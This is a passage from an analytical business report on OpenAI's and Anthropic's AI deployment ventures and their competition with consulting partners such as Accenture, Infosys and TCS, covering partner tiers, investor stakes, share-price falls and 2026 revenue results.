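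Google's position varies by measure even more than the two labs' positions do. Menlo found that Google's share of API spending had fallen from 21% to 9% in a year, which would give it a strong reason to seek new routes to customers. Yet 68% of companies running AI in production used Google Cloud or Gemini, Google's AI model, compared with 41% for OpenAI, according to VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026). The 68% includes companies that rent Google's computers, possibly to run other developers' models.

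In the same survey, only 10% of companies had a figure for the return on their AI infrastructure that their finance team had reviewed. A customer that can't show a return has little reason to buy more, whether the model comes from OpenAI, Google or anyone else.

Microsoft and Google may have copied the labs, or matched them to avoid losing customers, so the older precedents are better evidence of a common problem. Long before either lab had a model to sell, Microsoft had helped set up Avanade to install its products, and Palantir was sending engineers to customers. Rivalry better explains why OpenAI and Anthropic launched a week apart, why each reportedly barred its investors from backing the other, and why OpenAI offered a guaranteed return when Anthropic did not.

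## Consulting firms as partners, investors and rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic could have left installation to consulting firms, which had already agreed to do it and were training staff for the work. Both labs kept those agreements when they launched their own ventures, so they now sell through some of the firms they compete with. Both later put more money into training their partners' staff.

### Why the labs wanted engineers of their own

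Neither lab criticised its consulting partners in May, and Krishna Rao of Anthropic cited only the demand for Claude. According to a UBS report described in IANS's *Indian IT firms emerge as key partners for global AI labs* (2026), OpenAI's customers also wanted more help with its coding assistant, Codex, than it could give, so it brought in Accenture, Capgemini, Cognizant, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS). A shortage of engineers could therefore just as well lead a lab to sign up more partners as to start a services company.

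Consulting firms also work with several labs at once, which is a better reason for a lab to own a consulting firm itself. Infosys, for example, has partnered with both OpenAI and Anthropic. If an Infosys engineer using one lab's model finds that a rival's suits the client better, Infosys can switch models and keep the contract, but the first lab loses the sale.

Consulting firms may also be slow to use AI fully because of how they earn money. In *For Indian IT, OpenAI, Anthropic may redraw enterprise tech battle lines* (Das, 2026), Phil Fersht, who runs the research firm HfS, describes their business as "large labour pyramids", with many junior staff under a few senior ones. If a firm bills $200,000 a year for each of 20 people on a project, it collects $4 million. If AI agents let five people do the same job at the same rate, the firm collects $1 million and has to find other work for 15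 people.

This applies less to Accenture than Fersht's description suggests. Li Dan (2026) reported in *AI“砸饭碗”担忧暂缓！* ("Fears that AI will take jobs ease for now") that fixed-price projects made up more than 65% of Accenture's bookings (newly signed contracts) by the autumn. On these projects, the supplier keeps any saving in labour.

### The two partner programmes

More than 40,000 firms had applied to join Anthropic's Claude Partner Network by June, three months after it opened, and more than 10,000 consultants had passed its exams. Anthropic then introduced three tiers for firms that install Claude:

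| Tier | Certified staff | Customers with Claude in production | Published customer stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Preferred | 100 | 15 | 3 |
| Global Premier | 1,000 | 100, across at least three regions | 15 |

These are minimums, and the top tier also requires a joint business plan. The tiers count customers in production, so a firm can't reach the top by running pilots. Anthropic gives partners separate credit for bringing it new business.

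OpenAI began with its four Frontier Alliance partners and opened a wider programme on 14 June, with $150 million of funding. It aimed to have 300,000 certified consultants by the end of the year (OpenAI, 2026). Even if all the money went on training, that would be only $500 per consultant, compared with $10,000 per engineer in Anthropic's October programme. The consulting firms will presumably spend their own money too, but $500 pays for a short course, and learning to rebuild an insurer's claims process takes much longer.

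OpenAI is also piloting Forward Deployed Experts, a program that gives selected partners' staff access to its engineers' methods. This would do more than a certificate to close the gap between a partner and DeployCo, but so far only a few founding partners are taking part.

### Who serves which customers

Under the division of labour that Anthropic announced in May, Accenture, Deloitte, PwC and other integrators serve the largest companies and Ode serves mid-sized ones. Ode's named customers are consistent with this. LogicGate, Sphera, Chamberlain and the two accounting firms are not all small, but none is among the world's largest companies. By contrast, Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, named FedEx and BP as clients that were expanding their use of AI.

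Ode is more likely to compete with the small firms in Anthropic's network. A consultancy needs only ten certified people to reach the Select tier, and a firm that size will look for customers among the same community banks and manufacturers as Ode. Casper Studios was a Select partner until Ode bought it.

OpenAI has promised no such division. TPG says DeployCo's market is large enterprises, where Accenture and Capgemini also earn much of their money. OpenAI's consulting partners still bring it into large companies, though. For example, it worked with BCG at Agilent, which makes scientific instruments.

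### Selling through partners while competing with them

An integrator might spend three months persuading a manufacturer to try Claude, then run a successful pilot. If Ode then offers to build the production system for less, the integrator has in effect found Ode a customer. The integrator may recommend another lab's model to its next client, or not tell Anthropic about that client until the contract is signed.

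Anthropic offers partners "deal protection", which in the software industry usually means that the first firm to register a potential customer keeps the credit for the sale. Anthropic did not say in June whether this would also stop Ode from bidding. Two months before the venture launched, Anthropic's head of partnerships, Steve Corfield, had said he wanted to show that Anthropic was the AI company most committed to its partners, according to CRN's *Anthropic Pours $100 Million Into Claude Partner Network In Channel Push*.

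The labs have a strong reason not to upset the largest integrators, because these firms are also customers. Deloitte is making Claude available to 470,000 people. At $20 a month each, that would bring Anthropic about $113 million a year, about as much as 280 companies spending $400,000 each. Deloitte probably pays less per person, and many of its staff may never use Claude, but Anthropic would still need many mid-sized customers to replace Deloitte.

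Some investors also have stakes in firms that could compete with each other. Millward pointed out that funds run by Apollo, one of Ode's backers, own Trace3, a technology services firm that became an Anthropic partner in August. Ode and Trace3 could bid for the same project.

### Why three consultancies invested in DeployCo

McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini all invested in a company that could take some of their work. OpenAI did not explain why any of them had invested. Bain & Company, a consultancy that advises executives, is separate from Bain Capital, the private equity firm that helped lead the investment, and OpenAI listed the two separately.

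DeployCo had plenty of other investors, so the consultancies could not have stopped it by staying out. By investing, they at least share in its gains. Suppose a consultancy invested $50 million on the terms reported for the private equity firms, which guarantee 17.5% a year. After five years it would be due $112 million, a gain of $62 million. If the consultancy lost $80 million of work a year to DeployCo, at a 15% profit margin, it would forgo $60 million of profit over the same period, roughly cancelling the gain. OpenAI has not disclosed how much the consultancies invested or whether they have the guarantee.

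McKinsey and Bain & Company may also expect DeployCo to bring them work. Five engineers can build a claims system, but somebody has to persuade the board to pay for it and reorganise the 2,000 people who handle claims. Vikas Taneja of BCG said consultants' main strength was managing this kind of organisational change. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said the labs lacked direct access to boards and top executives, according to 赵. OpenAI replied that it often discussed AI strategy with boards.

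Capgemini has more to lose, because it does the technical work of connecting systems itself. It had also set up a dedicated unit to install OpenAI's products, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI signs Frontier Alliances with four major consultancies*, and a stake in DeployCo might help that unit get referrals. But OpenAI evidently did not require its partners to invest, since it did not name Accenture or BCG among DeployCo's investors.

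### The fall in share prices in May

Investors treated DeployCo as a threat from its first day. On 11 May, Accenture's shares fell by about 3%, Infosys's American shares by 4% and Cognizant's by 5%, according to MEXC's *Accenture (ACN) Stock Drops 3% as OpenAI Enters Deployment Services Market* (2026). The next day, the Nifty IT index of ten Indian technology companies fell 3.73% to its lowest close in three years, Modak (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Tomoro buy triggers sharp decline in Tech stocks*.

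Indian firms looked especially exposed because they grew by supplying large teams of engineers at lower wages than Western firms pay. Mahendra Dhillon, an adviser at the consulting firm MOAR Advisory, said the new approach left "almost no room for the 180-person team" that used to do such work (Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic move into services*). Analysts told Das that the two ventures were the most serious structural threat to the industry since offshore outsourcing began growing rapidly in the late 1990s.

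But DeployCo was only one cause of the fall. Outlook Business' *Nifty IT index hits 3-year low amid AI disruption fears* also cited American interest rates and a weak earnings outlook from HSBC. The bank's analysts thought spending on AI might be "crowding out" traditional IT services, according to Monnappa, Misra and Kashyap (2026). By the end of that day the index had lost about a quarter of its value since January, but only about a ninth of that loss came that day. TCS had already reported its first drop in annual dollar revenue since it listed in 2004.

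### How much work the ventures could take

Kevin McVeigh's team at UBS said talk of a threat to Accenture was premature, at least in the near term. Accenture had more than 700,000 staff, with 300,000 to 400,000 of them in engineering and delivery, while Tomoro brought OpenAI about 150 people.

The ventures have grown since then but are still small next to Accenture and TCS. If DeployCo has 500 engineers, Ode has 160, and each engineer brings in $1 million a year, the ventures' combined revenue would be $660 million. That is less than 1% of Accenture's yearly revenue of $74.2 billion and about 2% of TCS's $30 billion. Accenture's revenue grew by $4.5 billion in its last financial year, almost seven times that total.

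Headcount understates the threat if small teams can replace large ones. If Dhillon is right that five engineers with AI agents can do the work of 180 people, the ventures' 660 engineers could do the work of nearly 24,000. That is still equivalent to only about 3% of Accenture's staff.

Falling prices are a larger danger, because they affect contracts that the ventures never bid for. A client that hears five people can do the job will ask its existing supplier for a discount. The Indian firm HCLTech estimated that AI would reduce traditional IT services revenue by 2–3% a year. For a company the size of TCS, that comes to $600–900 million in the first year, about as much as the two ventures' combined sales in the example.

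### What the labs know first

The ventures' early knowledge of coming models, which both advertised at their launch, is a better reason to see them as a threat. Suppose Claude can't yet read an insurer's scanned forms reliably. An integrator quotes the network of physician practices 2,000 hours to build a separate scanning system. An engineer at Ode knows that a model due in three months will read the forms, so Ode quotes 200 hours and advises the network to wait. If both charge $300 an hour, the integrator bids $600,000 and Ode bids $60,000, and the integrator would lose even with 1,000 times as many staff.

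OpenAI promised its Frontier Alliance partners some insight into its plans, but it decides how much to tell them and when. By contrast, it describes DeployCo as an extension of itself. A lab also has good reasons to tell outsiders less, since Accenture works with its competitors too.

Das described a worse outcome for the consulting firms, in which the labs become the "control layer" of their customers' operations. Customers would run their AI agents on a lab's platform and take the lab's advice on what to automate next, while consulting firms competed on price for the remaining integration work. The firms might keep as many staff but earn much less from each.

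The labs could also hire away integrators' most valuable staff. Yugal Joshi, a partner at the research firm Everest Group, expected the labs to recruit senior people from services firms, as cloud computing companies had done when they expanded. Losing 200 people would matter even to a firm with 700,000 employees if those 200 knew the most about AI.

Infosys's chief executive, Salil Parekh, replied that large organisations rely on processes and knowledge, some of it unwritten, that off-the-shelf AI tools can't easily copy. His argument is good against a lab that sells only software but weaker against one that sends engineers to learn how the customer works. Even then, Infosys has a head start of many years with its existing clients. Sudhir Singh, who runs the smaller Indian firm Coforge, pointed to the need to monitor models and retrain agents after installation. Integrators can do that work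 for any lab's models, which may appeal to customers who don't want to depend on one supplier.

### Results by late 2026

Accenture's shares closed 18% lower on 18 June after the company forecast weaker sales. New bookings had fallen by 2% in the quarter to May, and Bloomberg Law's *Accenture Forecast Sends Stock Tumbling a Record 20%* (2026) blamed both AI and the conflict in the Middle East. The war had cost Accenture's business there $400 million that quarter, according to Stockopedia's *IT consulting firms fall after Iran war hits Accenture forecast*. The midpoint of Accenture's forecast was also about $400 million below analysts' expectations, so the war could explain most of the shortfall, unless analysts had already allowed for it.

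Accenture's next results, on 1 October, were much better. Fairfield (2026) reported in *Accenture CEO* that quarterly revenue rose 6% to $18.7 billion and bookings rose 4% to $22.2 billion. Full-year bookings reached a record $84.5 billion, and the shares gained almost 16% in a day. More than 400 clients began their first advanced AI work with Accenture during the year. Sweet called AI a "tailwind", but said Accenture would add staff more slowly in 2027.

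These results show that large companies were still hiring integrators for AI projects after the labs began offering to do the work themselves. They don't show how Accenture would fare against a large DeployCo, because DeployCo was still choosing its first customers two months earlier.

The Indian firms' recovery was weaker. TCS's revenue rose 2.4% from a year earlier to $7.64 billion in the quarter to September, and its annualized AI revenue was $3.1 billion, according to EconoTimes' *TCS and Infosys Report AI Metrics as ‘Anti-AI’ Thesis Lacks Flow Data* (2026). Infosys put AI at 10.5% of its revenue, but the two companies use different measures.

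Growth in AI revenue can hide a decline elsewhere. If TCS's AI revenue had doubled over the year, the rest of its business would have shrunk by about 3%, in line with HCLTech's estimate. Profit margins held up, at 24% for TCS and 21% for Infosys (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*), which suggests the firms cut their own costs about as fast as clients cut what they paid. The Nifty IT index rose 18% in October, but analysts quoted in Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026) cautioned that a broader recovery had not yet arrived.
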